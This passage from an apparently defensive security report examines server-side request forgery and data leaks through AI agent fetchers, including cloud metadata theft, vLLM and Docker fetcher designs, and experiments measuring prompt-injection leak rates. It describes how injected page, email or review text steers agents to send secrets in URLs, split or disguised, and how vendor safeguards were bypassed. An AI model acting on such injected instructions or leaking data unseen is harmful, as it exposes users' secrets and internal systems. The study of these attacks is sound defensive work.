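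The second flaw affected operators who had set the allowlist. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026), the check used the parser in Python's standard library, while the request went through a library with a different parser. The parsers followed different standards for web addresses and treated one character differently, so an attacker could get past the check and reach internal services. NVD's *CVE-2026-24779 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, dates the disclosure to 27 January 2026.

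The fix switched the check to the request library's own parser. But vLLM also had an asynchronous version of the fetcher, which can do other work while it waits for a download. That version used another request library with a third parser, so the check and the fetcher could read the same address differently. OSV's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026) describes how this difference undid the January fix on the asynchronous path.

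By June 2026, both versions of the fetcher passed on the address as rebuilt by the checking parser instead of the user's original text. This is better because it removes some of the oddities that parsers disagree about. But a request library may still parse the rebuilt address again, so the design falls short of the ideal of a single parser.

The other two flaws were in code that never used the shared fetcher. The batch runner, which processes a file of stored requests, had its own function for downloading audio. OSV's *GHSA-pf3h-qjgv-vcpr* (2026) reports that this function checked the protocol but not the host, IP address or any redirects. The flaw first appeared in version 0.16.0, so the developers added this unprotected route after vLLM had introduced the allowlist in 0.11.0. vLLM's September guide states that the allowlist now covers the batch runner too.

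In the August case, the code that prepared images and audio for one model made its own requests. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026), this bypassed both the domain allowlist and the restriction on local files. An attacker could make the server send requests and could also read any file the vLLM process could open. OSV lists version 0.26.0 as the fix but doesn't describe the code change. The natural repair is to send those downloads through the shared fetcher, which already enforces both limits.

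### Enforcing the rule in one place

vLLM's developers were right to put the allowlist in a shared fetcher. The weakness was that other parts of the program could still open connections without it. A project can reduce this risk by allowing only one module to use request libraries and having an automated test reject any new code that calls them elsewhere. Developers should also run the same tests of forbidden hosts and redirects against every feature that accepts an address, including its asynchronous and batch versions.

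A network rule outside the program would cover routes that the developers forgot. However, the October 2025 advisory warns against relying only on the orchestrator, the software that manages the programs in a cluster. The orchestrator can't easily distinguish requests that vLLM needs for its own work from requests that a user has caused. The shared fetcher receives addresses that are known to come from users, but it can check only the requests that pass through it. It is therefore best to use both controls, with a strict rule inside the program for user-supplied addresses and a broader network limit around it.

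Agents that can run code need the outer limit even more, because their code can open its own connections instead of using the fetcher, however well developers protect it. vLLM's guide describes an optional demonstration tool that takes Python code written by the model and runs it in a container, an isolated environment for software. By default, the container has no network isolation and may reach internal services and a cloud's metadata endpoint. The media allowlist doesn't apply to this code.

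These advisories cover one project, so they can't show how often model servers contain such flaws. Five advisories in just over ten months may partly reflect close scrutiny of a popular program. They are still strong evidence about how a fix can fail, because four of the five came after the project had added an allowlist. Two of those four involved parser disagreement, and the other two involved code that did not use the allowlist.

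### Docker's fetch tool

Docker's *Fetch Tool* describes a more complete design. The tool lets an agent read web pages, and Docker identifies it as an SSRF risk because injected text could supply an internal address. The tool checks the host name and the IP address separately.

The first check is optional. An operator can set either an allowlist or a denylist of domains, and the tool compares the host in each address with that list before making any network call. It repeats the comparison for every redirect, so if an approved site redirects to a forbidden host, the tool rejects the request before reading any data from the new host.

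The second check is on by default. Before connecting directly, the tool examines the resolved IP address and refuses private, local and other non-public addresses. This blocks DNS rebinding because the tool checks the same address it is about to contact. An allowlist entry doesn't override the check, so the tool still refuses to connect if an approved public name resolves to a private address.

The second check also partly makes up for a weakness in the first. The domain lists compare text, and Docker warns that they can miss alternative ways of writing a numeric IP address. If the address is private, the connection check should still catch it. It won't catch a public address on the operator's denylist, so Docker advises operators to list the other forms too or block the address at the network layer.

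The tool also protects credentials during redirects. An operator can attach fixed headers (lines of extra information) to its requests, such as one containing a token for an internal documentation site. If the site redirected the tool to another host and the headers went along, that host would receive the token. When a redirect leads to a different host, the standard library that the tool uses already removes a few sensitive headers, and Docker's tool removes every header the operator supplied.

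If credentials are removed on a redirect, a service that legitimately spans two hosts may reject the second request because it lacks a token. Docker also recommends an allowlist whenever headers contain credentials. Removing them on a redirect doesn't help if the agent's first request goes to the wrong host, because the tool attaches the operator's headers to every request it starts.

Some agents need to reach services on the same machine or an internal network, so Docker provides a setting that allows connections to non-public addresses. Docker warns that this setting alone exposes the agent to SSRF again, and strongly recommends combining it with an allowlist of the internal hosts the agent needs.

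The Docker tool has safer defaults than vLLM's media fetcher. It refuses internal addresses without any configuration and automatically applies any domain list to redirects. It accepts only requests to read pages, not to submit data, but without an allowlist it will contact any public website that its other rules permit. It therefore helps much more against inward steering than against outward steering.

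The connection check can't confirm which IP address a request will finally reach when the fetcher uses a proxy, because the fetcher connects to the proxy and the proxy connects to the website. Docker Desktop, the company's application for personal computers, can route some of the tool's traffic this way. In that case, Docker explains, the proxy "selects and enforces its own destination policy".

Docker limits this exception to host names in its own domains. Before using the Docker Desktop route, the tool normally looks up the name and requires its addresses to be public, but if the lookup takes longer than two seconds, the request can go ahead without it. Like any early check, even a successful lookup doesn't control the later connection. The risk is small because an outsider would need some control over Docker's domains to exploit the gap.

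An operator who sends all of an agent's traffic through an egress proxy can't rely on that restriction. The proxy has to check the resolved address when it connects, because the fetcher no longer can.

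## What did attacks on cloud metadata endpoints teach?

A cloud machine's metadata endpoint is one of the most important addresses for a fetcher to block, because a single reply can contain working credentials. Attacks on these endpoints led Amazon to redesign its own. The redesign works well against ordinary SSRF but much less well against an agent that can run code.

### Why cloud machines have metadata endpoints

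A program running in a cloud often needs other cloud services, such as file storage, and has to prove that it is allowed to use them. Developers used to write a password or key into the program or copy one onto each machine. *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes an alternative that AWS offered. The operator attaches a role, a named set of permissions, to a machine. Programs on the machine can then ask the metadata endpoint for temporary credentials for that role, and AWS replaces these credentials frequently. The endpoint also returns details of the machine, its network and its storage.

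The endpoint has a local address that only software on the machine can reach. In the original design, being able to reach that address was the only proof of identity. A program could request credentials without a password, which avoided the problem of delivering a first password safely.

SSRF breaks the assumption behind this design because a forged request to the endpoint comes from the machine itself. The endpoint returns the credentials, and the server may then pass them to an outsider.

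Stealing credentials is worse than exposing an ordinary internal page. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, points out in *State of Cloud Security* (2026) that cloud providers' interfaces are open to the internet by design, so a thief can use stolen credentials from anywhere. The thief no longer needs the flawed server and can do whatever the role permits until the credentials expire.

### The Capital One breach

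In March 2019, a former Amazon engineer, Paige Thompson, copied nearly 30 gigabytes of credit card application data from Capital One, a large US bank that rented servers from AWS. The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach* by Neto, Madnick and colleagues. The bank discovered the breach in July, after an outsider emailed it.

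Capital One was one of many victims. Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30, according to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the appeal over her sentence, *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025). A jury had convicted her of wire fraud and computer fraud in 2022.

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that some AWS customers had misconfigured their web application firewalls, which filter traffic on its way to a website. These errors allegedly let commands from outside reach the servers and obtain credentials for the customers' roles. The indictment doesn't mention SSRF. Drawing on analyses by a cloud security company and the journalist Brian Krebs, Neto and colleagues explain that Capital One's firewall relayed requests to the metadata endpoint, which returned credentials for the firewall's own role.

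AWS and the outside analysts agree on the mechanism. In an August 2019 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted by O'Gara (2019), AWS wrote, "we believe a Server-Side Request Forgery was used".

AWS and Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren disagreed about who was to blame. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services* quotes the same letter, in which AWS said that SSRF "was not the primary factor" and blamed the firewall's configuration and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". The senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a press release from Wyden's office, they said that Amazon's competitors had addressed SSRF several years earlier.

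AWS's point about permissions holds up, even though the company had an interest in blaming its customer. The forged request obtained the credentials, and the role's permissions determined what the thief could do with them. According to Neto and colleagues, the role gave access to more than 700 storage areas, although a firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications. They conclude that Capital One had not applied least privilege, the principle that each program should have only the access its work requires. Encryption did not make up for this. The bank said the unauthorised access "also enabled the decrypting of data".

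Permissions also seem to have mattered for the other victims. Thompson took credentials from at least 200 organisations but data from far fewer, and the Ninth Circuit notes that she downloaded data "if the credentials permitted". Part of the difference may reflect which victims interested her. She also used stolen credentials to create servers and mine cryptocurrency at the victims' expense, so stolen credentials can cost a victim money even if they don't give access to private files.

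In August 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess risks effectively before moving major operations to the cloud and for not correcting the problems promptly (OCC, 2020). Thompson was sentenced to time served and five years of supervision, with $40.7 million in restitution. The appeals court overturned the sentence as too lenient, but the trial judge later reimposed it, as reported in CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*.

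### How Amazon changed the endpoint

AWS introduced a second version of its Instance Metadata Service, called IMDSv2, in November 2019. The new version still relies on a request coming from the machine, but it adds steps that most forged requests can't complete:

1. A program first asks for a session token using PUT, a request method normally used to upload data. Fetchers usually read pages with a different method, GET. In many SSRF flaws, an attacker can choose the address but not the method.
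2. The endpoint refuses to issue a token if the request carries a header that proxies commonly add to identify the original caller. This blocks many requests that a misconfigured proxy has forwarded from outside.
3. The program must include the token in a header on every later request. An attacker who controls only the address can't add the header, and one who can't see the first reply doesn't know the token.
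4. The token lasts for a period the program chooses, up to six hours, and works only on the machine where the session began. An attacker who steals it can't use it from another machine.
5. By default, the reply containing the token can't travel beyond the machine. Each network packet carries a counter that drops by one whenever a device forwards it, and a device discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. AWS starts the counter at one, which stops a machine misconfigured as a router from passing the token to an outsider.

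The limits in the fourth step apply to the session token, not to the cloud credentials a program obtains with it. Those credentials have their own lifetime and can still work elsewhere.

AWS says its analysis of real vulnerabilities showed that requiring a PUT request and a token stops the vast majority of SSRF attacks. It gives no numbers, but the reasoning is sound. An attacker must control the request method and a header and also read a reply, and few link previews allow all three.

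The redesign protects a machine only if the operator turns off the old version. AWS initially left both versions on so that existing software would keep working. To help customers switch, it added a metric that counts requests made to the old version. It also labels credentials with the version that supplied them, so customers can make a storage service reject credentials from the old one.

Adoption of IMDSv2 has been slow. The 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* found that 32% of machines on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, required it. A year later, about half did, with older machines lagging behind (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025, *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*). These figures come from organisations that use Datadog's products, so they may not represent all AWS customers. The November 2026 edition doesn't update them.

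Older machines lag behind partly because of how the controls work. According to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*, customers can require the new version across an account. New machines configured to allow the old version then fail to launch, but existing ones that allow it keep running unchanged, so an operator has to find and update them separately.

### Google's and Microsoft's approaches

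Google's endpoint refuses any request that lacks a fixed header, according to Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata*. The header indicates that the request was intentional. It isn't secret, and software on the machine needs no further authorisation. Microsoft's Azure also requires a fixed header. Datadog noted in 2024 that both companies, unlike Amazon, enforced their protection by default.

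Requiring a fixed header stops an attacker who controls only the request's address, but AWS found many SSRF flaws that also let an attacker set headers, which defeats this check. IMDSv2 is stronger because it also requires a different HTTP method and a secret token. Still, a fixed header that is always enforced may protect more machines than a stronger check that half of them don't require.

Microsoft has since added a more fundamental control, the Metadata Security Protocol, which operators can enable on supported machines. Canonical's *Fortifying security for Ubuntu on Azure with Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* explains how it works on Ubuntu, Canonical's version of Linux. A trusted program on the machine intercepts each metadata request and identifies the process and user behind it. It signs the request only if that process and user are on an allowlist, and the endpoint rejects unsigned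 requests.

This replaces trust in the whole machine with trust in particular programs. Microsoft (2025) recommends first running the protocol in audit mode to record which programs use the endpoint, then building the allowlist and turning on enforcement. Microsoft lists some systems that the protocol doesn't yet support, including recent versions of Red Hat Enterprise Linux.

An allowlist of programs can still include a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its access. If a web application needs cloud credentials for its own work and also has an SSRF flaw, a forged request comes from an approved process. Developers can avoid this by running the code that fetches URLs as a separate process under its own user account and leaving that process off the list.

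### How well these protections work for agents

The table shows how each design applies to four kinds of agent if the tool returns replies to the agent and nothing else blocks the endpoint.

| What the agent can do | Fixed header | IMDSv2, with the old version off | Allowlist of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read pages through a simple fetcher | Protects | Protects | Protects if the fetcher is not listed |
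| Set headers but not the method | Does not protect | Protects | Protects if the tool is not listed |
| Set both headers and the method | Does not protect | Does not protect | Protects if the tool is not listed |
| Run code on the machine | Does not protect | Does not protect | Protects if the code cannot run as a listed program |

A fetcher that can only read pages fits the assumption behind IMDSv2's design. If injected text leads the agent to request the metadata endpoint, the fetcher can't start the session that IMDSv2 requires. A check on the resolved address, like the one in Docker's fetch tool, should stop the request earlier, and IMDSv2 is a second barrier if that check fails.

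Some agents have a more general tool that lets the model choose the HTTP method and headers, because many online services require specific ones. Such a tool can make the same requests as legitimate software. Requiring two linked requests is also a weaker obstacle with an agent than with a web application. An ordinary SSRF flaw may give an attacker no way to use the reply to a request, whereas an agent routinely uses one result in its next call.

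IMDSv2 treats an agent that runs code on the machine like any other local software. A program can get a token by following the correct procedure, even if the operator doesn't trust it. This includes malicious code in a software package that an agent installs. Datadog reports that the Shai-Hulud family of malware, which spreads through software packages, looks for temporary credentials in metadata services.

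Traffic from a container often takes an extra network hop through the host machine, so the default limit of one hop can keep a container from receiving a token. But some legitimate software in containers needs the endpoint, so AWS (2022) set the default limit to two for machines launched from images that require IMDSv2. An operator who runs an agent in a container on such a machine may unintentionally give it access to the host's role. Setting the limit back to one helps only if the container's traffic takes the extra hop.

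Li and Wang reached a metadata endpoint from a sandboxed browser, which shows that isolating a program from the rest of its machine doesn't necessarily isolate it from the endpoint. The fix is to block the endpoint with a network rule, in addition to updating the browser. vLLM's demonstration code tool needs the same kind of rule.

The domain allowlist that fixed Padilla's document-processing server suits a tool with a few known sources, but not one that has to read the open web.

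### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

The most direct way to protect a machine that runs an agent's code is to block the metadata endpoint. AWS lets customers turn it off, which suits a machine used only as a sandbox. Other software may need the endpoint for settings or credentials, so operators should check what uses it before turning it off. If the host needs access but the agent doesn't, a firewall rule can block access from the agent's container alone. The agent's code must not be able to change that rule.

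Removing the machine's role is a good second measure, because the endpoint then has no role credentials to return even if an agent reaches it. It may still return other sensitive material, such as the "user data" that operators supply when they create a machine, so operators should keep secrets out of that data.

Some agents need cloud access, for example to read files or call a model that the cloud provider hosts. Replacing the role with a permanent key would increase the risk. Datadog describes long-lived credentials as one of the most common causes of publicly documented cloud breaches, and recommends that programs reach hosted models through short-lived identities. Nearly half of the organisations in its study that used Google's Gemini service had long-lived keys for it.

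Developers can follow both Datadog's advice and the advice to remove the role by separating the work. The software that calls the model can run outside the sandbox with a role that permits only that call, while the agent's code runs on a machine without a role. If the agent's code needs cloud access, its role should cover only the files and actions the task requires.

Google Cloud lets a program request a token with fewer permissions than the machine's full set, but returns the full set by default. This option is useful for well-behaved software but doesn't restrain an agent, because the agent can still request the full set. The operator has to set the limit on the machine's service account, the identity its programs use.

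Narrow permissions take work to get right. Tafani-Dereeper recommends tools that compare the permissions a program has with those it uses, but warns that some seemingly harmless permissions let an attacker gain much wider access. For example, one standard AWS policy for buying software also lets its holder launch a machine with a more powerful role. Operators therefore need to check not only which files a role can read, but also whether it can create machines or assign other roles.

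Operators can also restrict a role's credentials to a particular private network. This would make it harder for a thief to use them from a home computer, but it doesn't stop an agent from using them on the machine where it obtained them, because those requests come from the expected network.

Rules of this general kind, which cloud providers call data perimeters, are becoming more common. Datadog found them in 55% of organisations using AWS in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. But it counted an organisation if any of its policies contained a relevant condition, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations restrict the roles on their machines. Only 2.3% used the organisation-wide policies that can apply such limits to many accounts.

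## How often do agents send data out through a fetcher they are allowed to use?

The published figures come from experiments in which researchers tried to make an agent leak data. They range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the wording of the attack and the software around the model. They measure how easily an agent can be steered into sending data out, but not how often this happens in everyday use.

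The experiments provide better evidence about defences than about how often agents send data out. Instructions to the model reduced leaks, but not reliably. Limiting which servers the agent could contact blocked every request to a server outside the limit.

### How an address carries data

When a program opens a web page, it sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. Besides the host name, an address can contain a path and parameters, such as the words a user typed into a search box. The server uses the path and parameters to decide what to return. Opening a page therefore always sends some information to the site's owner. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly record the addresses visitors request.

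Sending data out through an allowed fetcher is usually harmless. It becomes exfiltration when injected text leads an agent to put private material, such as the title of a confidential document, in the URL it requests. The request may happen in the background, for example when the agent loads an image or previews a link, so the user may not notice it.

A fetcher that can only read pages can therefore still send data. According to *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its own fetcher, even when a customer has arranged for Anthropic not to retain their data, a site's publisher may still keep any parameters in the addresses that Anthropic's model, Claude, requests.

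When an AI company runs the fetcher on its own servers, the customer may also be unable to see the leak. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero click ShadowLeak vulnerability* reports on a flaw, since fixed, in ChatGPT's research agent. Hidden text in an email could lead the agent to send an employee's details to an outside server. The researchers who found the flaw said the attack left no network evidence that a business customer could detect.

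### An experiment with one small model

Lan and colleagues measured outward steering by recording requests at the server that received them. Their agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small model that anyone can download. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The agent's session contained a made-up secret, and the page contained an instruction to send the secret to a collector, a server standing in for the attacker's. Everything ran on local machines.

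The researchers put the text in the page's title, description, body or link text. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the text asked for the secret in one request or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The collector received at least one request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. Redirects made almost no difference to this rate. The collector received a request in 238 of the 240 runs where the text asked for a single request, and in 185 of the 240 where it asked for pieces.

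In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's visible answer was harmless. A safety check on the answers alone would miss nearly all of these leaks, so operators also need to record the agent's tool calls and network requests.

In 120 control runs with benign pages, the agent never contacted the collector, which is good evidence that the injected text caused the requests. The controls don't establish Lan and colleagues' further claim that network traffic is a very clean signal of an attack, because the benign pages gave the agent no reason to contact that server. A monitor in a real product would have to distinguish harmful requests from many legitimate ones to unfamiliar sites.

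The 88.1% figure comes from a test that Lan and colleagues acknowledge favoured the attacker. They put the secret directly in the session, used a minimal system prompt and spelled out the format for tool calls, so the figure is not an estimate for deployed products. They also call their success rates a lower bound because their attack text was simple. That may be true of the agent they built, but a product with better protection could have a much lower rate.

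Splitting the secret weakened defences that inspect one request at a time, because each request contained only a fragment. The principle is sound, but the paper's figures for it are unreliable. For split data, it gives 26.3% for Leak@1, the share of runs in which the first request contained any part of the secret, and 15.8% for Leak@3, the share in which any of the first three did. Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1, because the first three requests include the first.

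At least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else. That also casts doubt on the paper's claim that splitting reduced leakage in the first request by 73%. The paper defines another measure, the share of runs in which every piece arrived, but gives no result for it, so it is unclear how often an attacker would have obtained the whole secret. It still makes sense to use the suggested defences of comparing the requests in a session with one another and limiting how many an agent can make.

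### Prompt rules and network rules

Lan and colleagues then tested defences on one of the 16 combinations, in which the agent opened the page directly and the body text contained an instruction to send the secret in one request. They ran each condition 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data reached the collector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
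| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around page content | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The stricter prompt told the model to treat web content as data and never to follow instructions in it. This helped, but the agent still leaked data in 20 of 30 runs. Delimiters, which mark where untrusted text begins and ends, had no effect on their own. Leaks fell from 20 to 17 when delimiters were added to the stricter prompt, a difference small enough to be chance.

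With the allowlist, the page misled the model as often as it did without a defence. The agent tried to send the secret in every run, but the software blocked every attempt. This is the paper's most useful result, although the test was easy because the collector's domain was not on the list. The test shows only that the code enforced its rule, and it doesn't cover an approved service that forwards requests elsewhere. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers could use compromised sites or redirects on trusted ones.

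The "redirect detection" filter blocked numeric IP addresses, certain domain endings and suspicious words in the path, one of which matched the study's own collector. The test involved no redirects, so the filter's name is misleading and the result doesn't support the paper's claim that analysing redirect chains is an effective control. Web security research does, however, give good reasons to check every address in a chain.

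The results for the other two filters are also hard to interpret. Both filters ran after the model wrote its request, so the model couldn't see them, yet it attempted far fewer requests when they were on. The paper suggests that the model avoided random-looking values because monitoring was active, but doesn't explain how the model could have detected the monitoring. It also suggests that the model sometimes disguised the secret, which would explain why the keyword filter was triggered in only 23.3% of runs. But disguised secrets should have passed the filter and reached the collector, and none did. A counting problem or a difference between batches of runs seems more likely, so the absence of recorded leaks is weak evidence that these filters work.

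*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested the same small model, qwen2.5:7b, along with five others. It also used a fake secret, and its tools only recorded what the agent tried to do. The agent had instructions to send the secret to one trusted host and nowhere else. With plainly worded attacks, qwen2.5:7b leaked the secret in 10% of trials. When the injected text presented the leak as a routine part of the task, the rate rose to 62.5%. Leak rates for this one model therefore range from 10% to 88.1%, depending on the rest of the set-up.

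OpenAI's GPT-4o never leaked data under the plainly worded attacks but leaked it in 40% of trials with the disguised ones. Running the disguised attacks twice under the same conditions gave 64 leaks in 160 trials the first time and 51 the second, so small differences between conditions mean little.

The wording of the defence also affected how often GPT-4o leaked the secret, in ways a developer could hardly have predicted. The model leaked it in 31.9% of trials with the original confidentiality instruction and 38.1% with none. With a broader instruction that banned sending the secret "in any form", it leaked in none of 120 trials. When Rahman and Kim removed that phrase but kept a list of specific forbidden actions, it leaked in 48.8% of trials.

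Rahman and Kim also tested SecAlign, a published defence which trains a model to ignore injected instructions. The trained model still leaked in 32.5% of trials. It resisted a simpler attack of the kind it was trained against, so the training worked but didn't carry over to protecting a secret in an agent with tools.

Filters that searched outgoing data for the secret had a similar weakness. One that looked for the exact text missed most leaks when the agent encoded the secret. An improved filter decoded the encodings its designers had anticipated but missed every leak that used one they hadn't anticipated.

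With a destination allowlist, the leak rate was 0%, which Rahman and Kim say follows from the allowlist's design. It blocks any data going to an untrusted host, whatever the data looks like. It also stops the agent from sending legitimate data to hosts that aren't on the list. Their agent took only one step per trial, so they didn't test what happens when an agent is refused and tries again.

### How results vary between models

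Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian compared seven models in April 2026 using their concert assistant, TicketOracle. The targets were internal pages rather than an outside collector, so the experiment concerns inward steering, but it still shows how much the choice of model affects whether an agent makes a request it shouldn't.

There were five scenarios. In the first four, the attacker typed directly into the chat:

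- **Port probing:** the agent reveals whether a service is running on an internal port.
- **Reading records:** the agent opens an administration page and repeats users' details.
- **Changing records:** the agent opens an internal address that deletes or alters data.
- **Blind change:** the agent does the same, but the page returns nothing.
- **Planted review:** the attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and the agent reads it when an innocent user asks about the concert.

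Each model had ten attempts at each scenario. The table shows how many attacks succeeded. The last column gives the results with a stricter system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

| Model | Port probing | Reading records | Changing records | Blind change | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
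| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct attacks succeeded in all 40 attempts against Llama and in none against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, even though the application had the same flaw throughout. Small changes to the task also affected the results. GPT-oss changed records every time the page returned a confirmation, but never when it returned nothing.

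The choice of model can greatly change the odds that an attack succeeds, but these results don't show why, because the models differ in maker, size, training and default settings. The TicketOracle results give little support to Lan and colleagues' argument that more capable models may be at greater risk because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. Rahman and Kim likewise found that GPT-4o resisted plainly worded attacks better than the smaller models did, though it often failed against disguised ones.

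The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Even ten independent attempts without a success would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in four, and these attempts weren't independent, because they were made one after another in the same conversation. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter as the request was repeated, which suggests that earlier answers influenced later ones. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also didn't adapt their wording to the models that refused.

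The table may also undercount harmful requests. Except in the blind scenario, an attack counted as successful only if the agent both made the request and reported the result to the user. An agent that deleted a record without mentioning it would have counted as safe.

The stricter prompt blocked all the direct attacks, but the planted review still succeeded against Llama every time. The list of addresses was only text in the prompt, so the model had to apply it, although Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list caught forbidden addresses before the model's reasoning could act on them. Llama acted on the planted review's claim that the list had changed. An allowlist in the application's code would have blocked the address whatever the model's output.

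They also conclude that the stricter prompt made Llama more vulnerable, because its score rose from 6 to 10. But they had added text to the review to overcome the stricter prompt, so the comparison isn't fair. With so few attempts, the rise could also be due to chance.

They recommend a repair that doesn't depend on the model. The model outputs the name of a concert, and the application builds the address itself from a list of valid concerts. The administrative service should also require a login, even for requests from the same machine.

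### Tests of newer models and finished products

Newer models do better in their developers' tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

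These rates are much lower than those for the small models, but they measure prompt injection in general rather than data leaving through a fetcher. The browser result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so safeguards around the model may account for part of it. A developer who connects the same model to a different fetcher can't assume the same protection.

Outside researchers can still find weaknesses that a developer's tests miss. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes a test by Johann Rehberger in which Anthropic's coding agent was asked only to summarize a page but ran an attacker's code. The attack succeeded up to 80% of the time. That rate isn't directly comparable either, because the attack involved running code rather than fetching pages.

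A mid-2026 comparison in VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* lists prompt-injection tests from Anthropic for four kinds of use and from OpenAI for one, but none from Google for its Gemini 3 models. A buyer therefore can't compare the three companies' agents on equal terms.

Rahman and Kim also tested the ChatGPT product. None of 48 valid trials leaked the secret, even though GPT-4o often leaked it when they used the model directly. But they checked only whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's replies. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, 95% of the successful attacks left the reply harmless, so Rahman and Kim's test could have missed secrets sent out through a fetcher.

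### Rules about where an address came from

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each added a fixed rule that limits what an agent can send in an address. The rules depend on where the exact address came from, not on the site's reputation.

OpenAI lets an agent open an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains it. The program that builds the index has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the address isn't in the index, either the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the address. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same mechanism applies to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool.

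OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites and found it wasn't enough on its own. A trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere, and a strict list would block much of the web. Frequent warnings could also teach people to click through them without reading. For similar reasons, Lan and colleagues object to asking users to approve every request. They add that users often can't tell whether a technical-sounding request is legitimate.

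*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar rule in Google's browser that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. Chrome also separates the sites an agent may read from those where it may click or type, to limit where data from one site can go. The first version of this design tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

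Anthropic's rule checks addresses against the conversation instead of a public index. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude could open only addresses that had already appeared in a user's message, a result from the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch. It couldn't open addresses that it had composed itself or that came from code running in Anthropic's containers.

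Each approach blocks some legitimate pages. A public index won't contain a link to a private document and may not yet contain a page published that morning. Anthropic's rule allows both if the user pastes in the address, but Claude can't open a page whose address it could easily work out.

Either rule should stop the basic attack that Lan and colleagues tested, because once the agent has added a secret to an address, that address is unlikely to be in a public index or to have appeared earlier in the conversation. Neither they nor Rahman and Kim tested such a rule, so their experiments don't show how often it would work.

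Researchers have found gaps in both approaches. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul extracted a user's personal details despite Anthropic's rule, because the rule accepted links inside pages that the tool had already fetched. An attacker could therefore put links on a hostile page, and the tool would accept them once it had fetched that page. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following those links, which also makes it harder for Claude to browse from page to page as a person would.

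Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recommends combining OpenAI's rule with storing replies for a short time and preventing repeat visits to the same address in one session, though a limited amount of data could still leak. The article adds that the rule protects only features whose developers have adopted it. In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) recorded ChatGPT sending out made-up personal data in an address it requested in February 2026, days after OpenAI described its safeguard. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no leak rate.

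A coding error can defeat even a simple rule. Claude Code's fetcher could open a list of trusted domains without asking the user. According to Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052*, older versions checked only the start of an address, so an untrusted domain could pass as a trusted one. Version 1.0.111 fixed the flaw. A sound check compares the whole host name with the list.

Rules about addresses also don't cover tools that send data in other ways, such as by submitting a form or posting a message. The agent in Rahman and Kim's experiment had such a tool, which could send the secret in the body of a request. These tools need their own limits on where they can send data.

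Anthropic warns that some risk remains even with its rule and advises against using the fetcher where Claude handles both untrusted content and sensitive data. If developers can't keep the two apart, they can turn the fetcher off or restrict it to known domains. They can also limit the number of requests, which Anthropic doesn't do by default. The tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which limits how much data a single request can carry, but a password or access key can easily fit.

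## Can a package cache undo a network restriction?

A package cache can undo a network restriction. It usually has internet access that its client machines lack, so the restriction on those machines holds only while the cache fetches nothing but packages. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 is the best-documented case of this protection failing.

### How a restricted machine installs a package

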